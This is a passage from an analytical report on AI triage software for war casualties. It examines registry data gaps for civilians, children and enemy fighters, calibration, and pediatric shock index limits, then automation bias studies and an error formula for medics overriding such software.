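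"Humanitarian" presumably refers mostly to local civilians. The table has no row for enemy fighters or detainees. Some may be among the humanitarian or "other" patients, but nobody could identify them from these categories.

Children are a sizeable minority of recorded casualties. In *Validation of the age-adjusted shock index for pediatric casualties*, Cuenca, Borgman and colleagues (2020) found that 3,439 of 42,790 registry encounters (8.0%) involved patients under 18. The proportions depend on which records researchers include. *An Analysis of 13 Years of Prehospital Combat Casualty Care* (Schauer, Naylor and colleagues, 2022) covered only casualties with some record of care or transport before hospital. Children made up 10.5% of that group, which included almost as many host-nation civilians (9,637) as American troops (10,182).

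The registry therefore contains many outsiders, but they are not a representative sample of the outsiders wounded in the war, because the coalition's admission rules kept out many local people with lesser injuries.

Other battles also produce a different mix of patients. *Notes from a field hospital south of Mosul* cites World Health Organization figures showing that 73% of recorded trauma victims in the fighting there from October 2016 to May 2017 were civilians. Of those civilians, 28% were under 15 and 25% were female. About one in five of all recorded victims was therefore under 15, compared with 8% under 18 in the registry. The Mosul figures are rough because recording was incomplete, but the gap is large.

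The registry mostly omits people who died before reaching a surgeon, because casualties were included only if they arrived alive or with resuscitation still under way. Deaths among American troops are recorded separately by the Armed Forces Medical Examiner System, which identified 5,344 battle-related deaths, according to *Patterns of Anatomic Injury in Critically Injured Combat Casualties*. An Afghan civilian who bled to death waiting for a helicopter would usually appear in neither system. A model trained only on the registry therefore learns little about deaths before surgery, although a medic's hardest decisions concern people who may die on the way.

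### Right order, wrong risk

Discrimination is a model's ability to put patients in the right order of risk, which the AUROC measures. A model can keep it and still lose calibration, the match between predicted and observed risk, when it meets a new group. Suppose that a model trained on soldiers gives civilians about half their real risk (the numbers are invented):

| Casualty | Predicted risk of death | Real risk | Place by predicted risk | Place by real risk |
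|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier 1 | 20% | 20% | 1 | 2 |
| Civilian 1 | 15% | 30% | 2 | 1 |
| Soldier 2 | 10% | 10% | 3 | 4 |
| Civilian 2 | 8% | 16% | 4 | 3 |

The model ranks the two soldiers correctly relative to each other, and does the same for the two civilians, so calculating a separate AUROC for each group would reveal no problem. In the mixed queue, though, each civilian is one place too low. Article 12 is largely about the order of treatment between sides, so calibration matters more for medical neutrality than the attention it gets in research would suggest.

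A trauma model can be poorly calibrated even in peacetime. In *Validation of the China mortality prediction model in trauma*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a Chinese model on 23,299 patients at a Beijing hospital, of whom 1.2% died. They reported an AUROC of 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.87) and called the calibration good, based on a Brier score of 0.02. That score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower is better. Giving every patient a 1.2% risk would have scored about 0.012. A well-calibrated model should not score worse than that, so this one probably ranked patients well but got their risks wrong.

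The main results reported for military models are nearly all about discrimination, meaning how well a model separates patients who die from those who survive. In *Early mortality risk prediction in acutely injured service members*, Le, Cook and colleagues (2025) trained six kinds of model on 32,735 American service members injured between 2003 and 2023. The models' AUROCs for death in hospital ranged from 0.723 to 0.985. Le and colleagues write that such tools could help civilians too, but they report no test on civilians and no calibration. One of their strongest predictors was the Injury Severity Score, which a medic at the roadside doesn't have because doctors calculate it from the injuries they have diagnosed.

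Lammers, Marenco and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning for Military Trauma*, used data on 22,158 registry patients to train and test models that predicted who would need a massive transfusion. Every model was more than 90% accurate, but only 7.4% of the patients needed one, so a model that always predicted "no" would have been 92.6% accurate. The team trained the models on 70% of the patients and tested them on the other 30%. This guards against a model that has memorised its cases, but both sets of patients came from the same registry, with the same hospitals and much the same mix of people, so the test cannot show how well the models would work for a group that the registry barely covers.

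### A five-year-old with a pulse of 110

The clearest test across patient groups is of the shock index, which is heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two pressure readings). The index rises when someone bleeds, because the heart speeds up and the pressure eventually falls. In adults, a value above 0.9 is commonly treated as a warning sign.

A five-year-old with a heart rate of 110 and a systolic pressure of 100 has a shock index of 1.10. By the adult rule, the child is in danger and might be treated before an adult who is bleeding. But healthy young children have faster hearts and lower blood pressures than adults. *Shock Index, Pediatric Age-Adjusted Predicts Morbidity and Mortality in Children* describes an adjusted limit, which is the highest normal heart rate for the child's age divided by the lowest normal systolic pressure. Cuenca and colleagues used a limit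 of 1.2 for ages four to six, which puts this child within the normal range.

The adjusted limits had done well in civilian hospitals. Cuenca and colleagues tested them on 3,145 children treated in Iraq and Afghanistan whose records had both measurements. The table shows how well an index above the limit identified children who later had a massive transfusion.

| Age | Children | Limit | Transfused children flagged | Other children flagged | AUROC, adult limit | AUROC, age limit |
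|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 396 | 1.2 | 73% | 65% | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 4–6 | 576 | 1.2 | 63% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 7–12 | 1,356 | 1.0 | 80% | 43% | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 13–17 | 767 | 0.9 | 77% | 38% | Same limit | Same limit |

For the youngest children, the adult threshold was no better than chance, and adjusting it for age barely helped. Among children aged four to six, 91 had a massive transfusion. The age-adjusted threshold missed about 34 of them and raised about 194 false alarms. Cuenca and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but with 91 children the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 72%. Death was no easier to predict, and the threshold missed about a third of the 54 children in this age group who died.

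Cuenca and colleagues see some use for the score because most children below the limit did not need a massive transfusion. However, 84% of all the children in this age group managed without one, compared with 89% of those below the limit. An index of 1.10 therefore reduces the five-year-old's estimated chance of needing a massive transfusion from roughly 16% to 11%, which should make a medic a little less worried but does not rule out the need for one.

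The most likely reason for the failure is the kind of wound. Researchers developed the limits on civilian children with blunt injuries, such as those from car crashes, whereas explosives and high-velocity rifles caused many of the injuries in the registry. The team also had no times for the measurements, so they used each child's highest heart rate and lowest blood pressure. These may not have occurred at the same time, which may have added false alarms.

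A medic in the field also has to guess the child's age. Borgman, Matos and colleagues (2012), in *Ten years of military pediatric care in Afghanistan and Iraq*, note that language barriers and missing birth records made ages uncertain. The index's limit drops from 1.2 to 1.0 at the seventh birthday, so a medic who takes the five-year-old for seven would get a false alarm at 1.10. Malnutrition could cause the opposite error, because an underfed seven-year-old may look five, and the same reading would then pass as normal.

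A patient's size also affects how dangerous a given blood loss is. Bibbens, Stallings and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Mortality in Deployed United States Military Treatment Facilities*, studied 5,695 children in the registry from 2001 to 2022, of whom 9.4% died. The median blood loss was 12.1 ml per kilogram of body weight among those who died and 2.9 ml among survivors. For a 20 kg child, 12.1 ml per kilogram is about a quarter of a litre. The same volume is only 3 ml per kilogram for an 80 kg soldier, so a program that recorded the volume lost but not the patient's weight would badly underestimate the severity of the child's bleeding.

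### Local adults, women and enemy fighters

For local adults, most of the evidence is death rates rather than tests of prediction scores. Borgman and colleagues found that 8.5% of 4,743 children, 7.1% of 16,292 local adults and 3.0% of 22,995 coalition soldiers in the trauma registry died. The soldiers' rate was lower partly because their injuries were milder, with a median Injury Severity Score of 5, against 9 for both local groups. Children died more often than local adults despite having the same median score, so a model that relied heavily on that score would probably underestimate the children's risk.

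After adjusting for severity, consciousness, blood chemistry, burns and age, Borgman and colleagues found that girls' odds of dying were 1.73 times those of boys (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 2.52). If a model that doesn't use sex correctly gives a boy a 10% risk of death, a girl with the same readings would have a risk of about 16% (12% to 22% across the confidence interval). The reason is unknown, but Borgman and colleagues suggest cultural and social influences, or illnesses that the hospitals had not recorded. *An Analysis of Outcomes and Interventions for Female Pediatric Casualties*, by Gale, Koons and colleagues, compared the sexes in a similar set of registry records, but included only 784 girls, compared with 2,655 boys.

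Adult women are scarcer still, making up 863 (3.1%) of Schauer's 28,222 adults. If they died at the overall rate of 4.5%, a model could be tested on only about 39 deaths. If it correctly predicted 31 of them, its measured detection rate would be about 80%, but its true rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 89%. The records are also a poor guide to older civilians, because half of the adults were between 21 and 30. The main results for the military models are not broken down by sex, age or the patient's side, so the models could perform poorly for any of these groups despite good overall figures.

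The largest gap concerns enemy combatants. *A Comparison Between Patients Treated at a Combat Support Hospital in Iraq* (Schreiber, Zink and colleagues, 2008) comes closest to studying them, but it did not test a prediction model. Its summary includes enemy forces among the "non-coalition" patients, alongside Iraqi troops and civilians, while the definition in its methods leaves out enemy forces. Under either definition, readers can't tell how wounded enemy combatants fared.

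A defence ministry that claims its software is equally accurate for all sides would therefore have to produce unpublished data. The registry's public categories would not help much, because even if all 127 of Schauer's "other" adults were enemy fighters, the overall death rate would give about six deaths, far too few to check a model. A force could collect the missing data without experimenting on prisoners. It could record how captured wounded fare under ordinary care and compare the results with what the model would have predicted.

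### Why the same readings can mean a different risk

At the hospital in Tikrit that Schreiber and colleagues studied, explosions caused 62.2% of the coalition's injuries and gunshots 9.5%. Among non-coalition patients, explosions caused 20.9% and gunshots 66.7%. Soldiers in body armour also have different wounds from people without it, so a model trained mostly on blast injuries to people in armour may underestimate how often explosions cause penetrating chest wounds in unarmoured civilians.

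**Late arrival** changes the meaning of a pulse or blood pressure reading. A young man with a heart rate of 120 half an hour after being wounded may still be losing blood, but one with the same rate six hours later has either stopped bleeding or developed another problem, such as infection. Schauer and colleagues found that 77.9% of the casualties in their registry travelled by air. Models trained on those casualties could therefore also fail for a force's own soldiers in a war like Ukraine's, where drones keep helicopters away.

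A language barrier can distort the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score for consciousness that was among the five most influential predictors in Le and colleagues' models. Part of the score depends on whether the patient gives sensible spoken answers, so a medic without an interpreter may mark a frightened but fully alert prisoner as confused. That error would raise the prisoner's predicted risk, so mistakes can lead to overestimates of risk as well as underestimates.

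**Unrecorded deaths after transfer** give a model false outcomes to learn from. Borgman and colleagues counted coalition soldiers' deaths in Germany and the United States as well as in the war zone, but counted local people's deaths only at the deployed hospital. A local patient who died in a provincial clinic a week after leaving would appear as a survivor. Suppose that 71 of 1,000 local patients die in the military hospital and 20 more die after leaving it. The real death rate is 9.1%, but a model would learn 7.1%. A calibration test would not detect the error, because it would use the same false outcomes.

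The bias can also disadvantage soldiers. Schreiber and colleagues counted deaths only until patients were discharged from the Tikrit hospital. Coalition patients stayed two days on average before moving on and non-coalition patients eight, so the study probably missed more coalition deaths. Anyone training or checking a model needs to know when counting stopped for each group, and should compare deaths within a fixed period, such as 30 days, where they can trace the patients.

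**Pulse oximeters**, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, tend to read too high on dark skin. A 2020 study by Sjoding and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* compared them with arterial blood tests in American hospital patients. When the clip showed a tolerable 92% to 96%, the blood test showed less than 88%, meaning the patient was short of oxygen, in 11.7% of readings from Black patients (95% confidence interval 8.5% to 16.0%) and 3.6% of those from white patients (2.5% to 4.7%). The patients were civilians, but skin colour affects the readings in the same way in war. Blood oxygen is one of the four readings in the Polish evacuation system, so where the two sides differ in skin colour, this error could bias the system against the side with darker skin.

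In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance asking manufacturers to test their oximeters on at least 150 people across a range of skin tones. Its 2013 guidance had asked for at least ten people, two of them with dark skin. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, but a military buyer can require the stricter test in its contracts. Better tests for new models will not fix the older oximeters that medics already carry. Until oximeters improve, a program should treat a borderline reading as uncertain, and a medic should give more weight to laboured breathing than to a reassuring oximeter reading.

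### Recalibrate, build separate models, or refuse to score

The easiest repair is recalibration, in which developers keep the model and correct its predicted risks. They often do this by multiplying the odds (the chance of death divided by the chance of survival) by a factor estimated from the new group. In the invented queue above, a factor of 2.3 raises the civilians' predictions from 15% and 8% to 29% and 17%, which puts all four casualties in the right order. Hospitals can recalibrate again as their patients change. *Massive Transfusion Protocol Predictive Modeling in the Modern Electronic Medical Record* (Lao, Poisson and colleagues, 2021) describes a transfusion model with four inputs, which the team built into an American hospital's records partly because its output allows periodic recalibration.

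An army would find recalibration harder, because it depends on knowing who died. With 400 recorded deaths, about as many as Borgman and colleagues had for children, the ratio of real to predicted deaths is uncertain by about 10% either way. With 50 deaths, the uncertainty is about 28%. Recalibration also can't fix a score that ranks patients badly. Multiplying every toddler's odds by the same number doesn't change their ranking, and the adult shock-index alarm didn't rank toddlers usefully in the first place.

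Applying a separate factor for civilians or enemies also creates a legal problem. The program would need each patient's group as an input, and a setting that raises an enemy's estimated risk could later be changed to lower it. Correcting for the causes of the error, such as age, missing armour and hours since the injury, would be safer because these are medical facts about anyone on either side. Even correct risk estimates need careful use. If a program treats everyone above a certain risk as beyond saving, raising civilians' estimates could move some of them from the front of the queue to the back.

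Separate models can learn patterns that a single multiplier cannot. Lammers, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Utilization of Machine Learning Approaches to Predict Mortality in Pediatric Warzone Casualties*, trained models only on children from the registry, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.975. The result is promising, but it rests on 2,007 children and about 143 deaths, and the headline figures don't include calibration. Splitting the children into smaller groups soon leaves too little data. Cuenca and colleagues, for example, had 50 infants under one, two of whom died.

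Civilian hospitals have far more records. *Machine Intelligence for Outcome Predictions of Trauma Patients During Emergency Department Care* (2020) used records from about 300,000 American children and 1.7 million adults. Its model for children was nearly always right when it gave no warning, but only 8% of its warnings were correct (95% confidence interval 7% to 9%). A single model for all ages generally performed between the separate models for children and adults, which suggests that including age can partly replace separate models. But civilian data have the same problem that made the shock index fail. Borgman and colleagues cite an American study in which 93% of injured children had blunt injuries and 2.9% died.

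The third option is for the software to give no score to anyone outside the population on which developers tested it. This is the most honest choice for an enemy fighter today, and it takes developers almost no work, but it puts a burden on medics and patients. A medic has to assess the unscored casualties by hand, and in a mixed group they will mostly be civilians, children and prisoners. If the screen shows a ranking of soldiers beside a list of people marked "not scored", a hurried medic will be tempted to work through the ranking first.

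A force could avoid this by having the software rank either everyone in a queue or no one. If it cannot score one of the casualties, it should show only the measurements, and the medic should sort everyone by the ordinary two-pass method. The soldiers would lose whatever benefit the model offered them, and in a city like Mosul the ranking would be switched off most of the time. An army that found this unacceptable would have a practical reason to collect the missing data.

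## When do medics follow a wrong recommendation or reject a right one?

A risk model that ranks a wounded civilian too low does harm only if someone acts on the ranking. Armies expect medics to catch such mistakes, but medics may miss them because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Medics may also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgment.

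Researchers divide automation bias into two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a medic acts on a wrong prompt, such as a red alert for a soldier who is only out of breath. In an error of omission, the medic misses something the program did not flag, such as a bleeding prisoner without a sensor. Errors of omission matter more for medical neutrality, because the casualties without sensors or medical files are mostly enemies and civilians. These errors are harder to study, and most of the experiments described here measured only errors of commission.

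An article on targeting in War on the Rocks (2026), a military affairs outlet, describes a related failure called the "triage trap". The software shows a commander a single "best" target and filters out alternatives the commander might have preferred. A casualty screen that listed only the three top-ranked patients would likewise hide patients the medic might have treated first.

### Reasons to defer and reasons to refuse

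The simplest explanation for automation bias is that trusting the program **saves effort**. If a program is right 98 times in 100 and each check takes a minute, a medic who checks everything will spend about 50 minutes for each error found, and will probably stop checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review in which people made more errors from automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A better program could therefore leave its users less likely to catch its remaining mistakes.

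**Divided attention** makes a recommendation harder to check. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* lists complex tasks, mental load and the effort of verification as the main influences on over-reliance in health care. A medic who is holding pressure on a wound while listening to the radio faces all three.

**Assumed authority** means believing that a system has abilities its designers never gave it. For instance, a medic might assume that a program issued by headquarters works as well for children as for adults.

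Fear of blame can lead medics to follow a program's recommendation or to reject it. A medic who follows the recommendation can cite it afterwards instead of having to defend a personal decision to overrule it. But in *Intention to Use Large Language Models Among Clinical Nurses in China*, an interview study, nurses worried that they would be held responsible for errors that began with an AI suggestion, and many felt they could not confidently rely on the software. The effect on medics may therefore depend on which decision they expect their superiors to punish.

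### Cadets, soldiers and targets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested both tendencies in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had to go by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. The comparison group was 702 university-educated members of the public from nine countries, aged 25 or under, who had done the same task in 2022.

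After five practice pictures, participants judged ten more under a limit of 7 or 10 seconds, with some features partly or fully hidden. They answered, received advice and could then change their answer. Eight of the nine conditions combined three features of the advice:

- it came from an AI or from a human analyst
- the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested or as still in testing
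- the advice was right or wrong

Participants in the ninth condition received no advice. The main analysis covered AI advice on the five easier pictures, where participants could check the answer themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed the AI when its advice was wrong (adjusted, with 95% confidence interval) | 8.3% (4.4% to 12.1%) | 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%) |
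| Recorded as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between the two possible answers, and people who are guessing have little reason to resist advice. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. But they could not randomly assign people to a military education, so the experiment doesn't show that West Point's teaching caused the difference.

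The figures for rejected advice probably overstate algorithm aversion. They come from 516 cadet trials, close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 is 524). In many of them, the AI must have agreed with a cadet who was already right, and keeping that answer seems to have counted as rejecting the advice.

Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but the label in the experiment was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A similar label could mislead a medic treating civilians if the triage program had been tested extensively but only on soldiers.

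*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in which participants approved strikes more readily on information from human intelligence officers than from an AI system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it closed when participants received more detailed information. The study's abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a real targeting system. The experiments did not compare responses to right and wrong advice, so they show a preference for human sources but not that it led to worse decisions.

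In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) had participants make simulated shoot-or-don't-shoot decisions with and without an AI that labelled objects on the screen. The labels had no significant effect in simple scenes where participants felt confident in what they saw for themselves.

### Doctors and nurses who received wrong advice

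Wrong advice did more damage in several clinical experiments. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

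Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. The adjusted gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores in those cases by about 28 points.

Nurses showed a similar pattern in a patient-monitoring simulation reported in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025). The 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses had to recognise patients who were heading for an emergency. According to AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*, accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, but inaccurate ones sharply reduced it.

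A program's early success can make its later errors more harmful. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Medics could come to trust a triage program in the same way if their unit used it for months on its own soldiers before any civilians arrived.

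Doctors did much better in a more realistic setting. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI's recommendation. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting those where they asked for a senior opinion. But they said they would also stop 29% of the safe ones.

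If 50 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors who behaved like this would stop about 42 of them, along with about 276 of the 950 safe ones. Some of those 276 decisions might be reasonable, since nobody knows the ideal dose. The unsafe doses were also extreme, which made them easier to spot.

Low overall figures for automation bias can be misleading when the AI rarely errs. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists' accuracy got worse after AI advice in 0.6% of 5,264 observations. But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, and 12 of those, or one in ten, met the strict definition of harm from adopting its error.

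Over-reliance and aversion also don't simply trade off against each other. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared doctors' responses to two kinds of AI. Over-reliance was similar, at 23.9% and 27.4%, but aversion to correct output was 4.6% with one and 52.9% with the other. The 52.9% figure rests on only 37 cases of aversion, but it suggests that a military force would have to measure both errors for the product it uses.

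### Tired medics under fire

None of these experiments tested people after two nights without sleep or under gunfire. Sleep loss causes lapses of attention, noise can drown out an alarm or a patient's breathing, and time pressure shortens the second look that might reveal a mistake. These conditions make a program's advice harder to check, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, links harder checking with more deference. Exhausted medics would therefore probably miss more of a program's errors. The Pakistani trial's registration, as reproduced by MedPath, lists time constraints and fatigue among the suspected causes of automation bias, but the trial gave all the doctors the same 75 minutes.

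Stress may also make people reject correct information. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the crew, under extreme stress, overrode the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

A registered study, MedPath's *Conversational AI in Tactical Casualty Care*, compares combat medics' ventilator settings with and without GPT-4. The medics serve in the Czech armed forces and work through ten simulated scenarios, according to the trial listing on Syfrah. The comparison can show whether the AI helps on average, but not how often medics would catch a planted error. The American and British trials of preference-matched software measured willingness to delegate. None of these studies measured how well tired or hurried medics check triage software that is sometimes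 wrong.

The targeting studies are a poor guide to triage in two respects. A soldier who distrusts the AI can decline to strike, which is usually the cautious choice, but a medic has no such option because passing over one casualty means treating another. The cadets also had all the information they needed in the picture, while a medic can't see bleeding inside a torso.

Desk diagnosis is closer to triage in its content, but the Pakistani doctors had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case. The percentages from either kind of study are not a sound basis for predicting error rates in combat. Medics are more likely to show the same general pattern, resisting advice that contradicts what they can see and deferring to it when they can't judge for themselves. If so, a medic would overrule a program that missed a severed leg but might well accept one that missed internal bleeding.

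Bias against one side would be especially hard to catch because a ranking that puts a civilian one place too low looks ordinary, unlike the extreme doses the intensive-care doctors were looking at. Loyalty could make this worse, since a medic who prefers comrades has little reason to check a ranking that favours one and a motive to doubt a ranking that favours a prisoner. Automation bias and algorithm aversion would then both disadvantage the prisoner. This is only an argument, but researchers could test it by planting the same errors in two sets of cases, with the patients' uniforms swapped in one.

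### What reduced the errors, and what did not

Training has not been shown to be enough to keep doctors from following wrong advice. The Pakistani doctors followed it despite their 20-hour course. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse.

A simple warning did little to reduce errors while people were using the AI. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which participants classified patterns of dark and light cells, some with help from a simulated AI that was wrong about one type of pattern. On that type, people made errors 4% of the time without the AI, 35% with it, and 32% with both the AI and a warning. The warning helped more in a later phase that tested whether people had picked up the AI's bias, where the error rate was 15% with a warning and 24% without.

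**Explanations** do not reliably help clinicians reject wrong advice. A vignette study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), found that biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing doctors the model's reasoning did not reduce the influence of its biased answers. The intensive-care doctors spent no more time looking at explanations when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

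The format of a model's explanation seems to matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested several formats on radiologists. According to the summary *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, while a list of possible diagnoses made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

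Citations can make wrong advice more convincing. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that the accuracy of 46 doctors rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with AI help. When a citation appeared to support the advice, doctors who had been wrong adopted a correct answer 77% of the time, up from 34%. But doctors who had been right resisted a wrong answer only 35% of the time, down from 92%.

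If these rates hold, and either the doctor or the AI is right in each disagreement, supporting citations improve the final answers only when the AI is right in more than 57% of disagreements. Citations raise the share of correct final answers from 46% to 69% when the AI is right in 80% of disagreements, but lower it from 69% to 52% when the AI is right in 40%. A program might exceed 57% for soldiers but not for wounded prisoners, so the same citations could help one group and harm the other.

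**Displaying confidence** has had the most encouraging result. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light colour and a numeric confidence rating averaged from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't show which part of the display helped.

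A medic could read a traffic light quickly enough under fire, but it can warn only about errors that the other models detect. If all the models were trained on records with few enemy wounded, they could make the same mistake and the light would show green. Running several models would also be a burden for a unit whose only computer is an offline laptop.

**Deciding before seeing the advice** may help medics resist wrong recommendations, but this is largely untested. The cadets and the intensive-care doctors both made their own decisions first, and both resisted most wrong advice. Neither study included a group that saw the advice first, so the order may not be the reason. A 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Both led to better overall diagnostic performance than conventional resources,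 but the trial doesn't show which order better protects a doctor from wrong advice.

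## How should a medic's power to override advice be designed?

Medics who can overrule a triage program will correct some of its mistakes but also replace some of its right answers with wrong ones. Designers influence how often each happens through what the screen shows, when the advice appears and how much work it takes to override.

### When an override reduces errors

Suppose that a program errs with probability *e*. The medic corrects a wrong recommendation with probability *d* and spoils a right one with probability *f*. The share of final decisions that are wrong is then:

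*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first part is the program's errors the medic misses, and the second is the errors the medic adds. In this example with invented numbers, *e* is 0.10 and *f* is 0.05.

| Medic's power | Program's errors missed | Errors added | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Override, *d* = 0.5 | 5% | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| Override, *d* = 0.3 | 7% | 4.5% | 11.5% |

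A medic must catch more than 45% of the program's errors to do better than the program alone. One who catches half does slightly better, and one who catches 30% does worse.

A medic's overrides reduce errors only if *d*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*, where *e* is the program's error rate and *d* and *f* are the shares of its wrong and right recommendations that the medic rejects. At a 10% error rate, the medic must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the program errs only 2% of the time, a medic who rejects 5% of its right recommendations raises the error rate to 4.9%, even after catching every mistake. But if it errs 30% of the time, as it might for people whom its training data barely cover, the same medic needs to catch only 12% of its mistakes to reduce errors. This medic's overrides could therefore harm soldiers on balance and help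 prisoners.

In Festor and colleagues' simulation, intensive-care doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. By this formula, they would improve on an AI only if it was wrong more than about a quarter of the time. This underestimates the doctors, because the formula counts every safe dose they stopped as an error.

The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful. At *d* = 0.3, the medic corrects three errors per hundred decisions and introduces four and a half. The override is still worth having if the corrected errors are, on average, more than one and a half times as harmful as the new ones. That could easily be true if the medic rescues people the program missed and mostly errs by treating stable patients too early.

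It also leaves out that a medic who rightly rejects a recommendation may choose a wrong alternative, that checking takes time from other patients, and that moving one casualty up the queue moves another down. Nor does it account for how *d* and *f* can change with fatigue, training and the design of the screen.

### ATRACT, a drone that advises a medic

The British research project ATRACT set out its plans for human oversight in some detail. Edge Hill University led the project with three other universities from April 2023 to April 2026, and the original plan included field-testing. The project's drone carries cameras to find wounded soldiers, while a sensor on each soldier's chest records heart rate, breathing, posture and movement. In *ATRACT*, Ahmad, Pina and colleagues (2026) describe software that combines the video and sensor readings at a base station and rates each injury as low,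 mild or severe. The frontline medic receives the results and decides whom to treat first.

Lee and colleagues do not intend the system to operate above "Autonomy Level 3". They describe a drone that supplies information while qualified staff keep authority over each casualty's category, treatment and place in the evacuation. This description is a better guide than the number, because level 3 on the best-known scale for cars means that the vehicle drives itself in some conditions.

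The project's developers work through the *ATRACT Project AI Ethics Checklist*, by Lee, Kenning and colleagues. It requires a way for medics to override the system or reject its information, and a record of which data and which model led to each recommendation. It also provides for a kind of appeal, in which the medic repeats the triage and updates the casualty's status. Other items cover electronic interference, the risk of revealing people's positions to the enemy, and medics relying on the drone too much or too little. One example applies medical neutrality by putting a badly wounded civilian ahead of a less seriously wounded allied soldier. The checklist mostly names features that developers should provide, and does not specify how many seconds an override may take or how long it lasts.

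Most of the system was still untested in February 2026, and Lee and colleagues do not expect anyone to deploy this version. Three months later, Ahmad and colleagues reported 85.7% accuracy for software that recognises six actions. Healthy school cadets acted out the actions for the drone, and the team altered some of the cadets' sensor readings to resemble those of intensive-care patients. Nearly all the accuracy figures are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests the test may have used as few as seven clips. If the software got six of seven right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%.

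Neither paper reports a trial in which medics accepted or rejected the drone's advice, and Ahmad and colleagues leave integration with medics' decisions to future work, so nobody can put values for *d* and *f* into the formula for ATRACT. The University of Aberdeen's *Can AI ease the pressure in front line emergency care?* describes a civilian project that plans to evaluate a trauma decision aid called AI-TRiPS with doctors and paramedics across London's trauma system. That project may come closer to providing such values, because it could show how clinicians use this kind of advice with real patients, though not under fire.

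### What the medic sees, and when

Having medics decide before they see the advice is a largely untested safeguard, but it is easy to try. An app could show its category for a casualty only after the medic has entered one. If this took five extra seconds per casualty, it would add 75 seconds for fifteen casualties.

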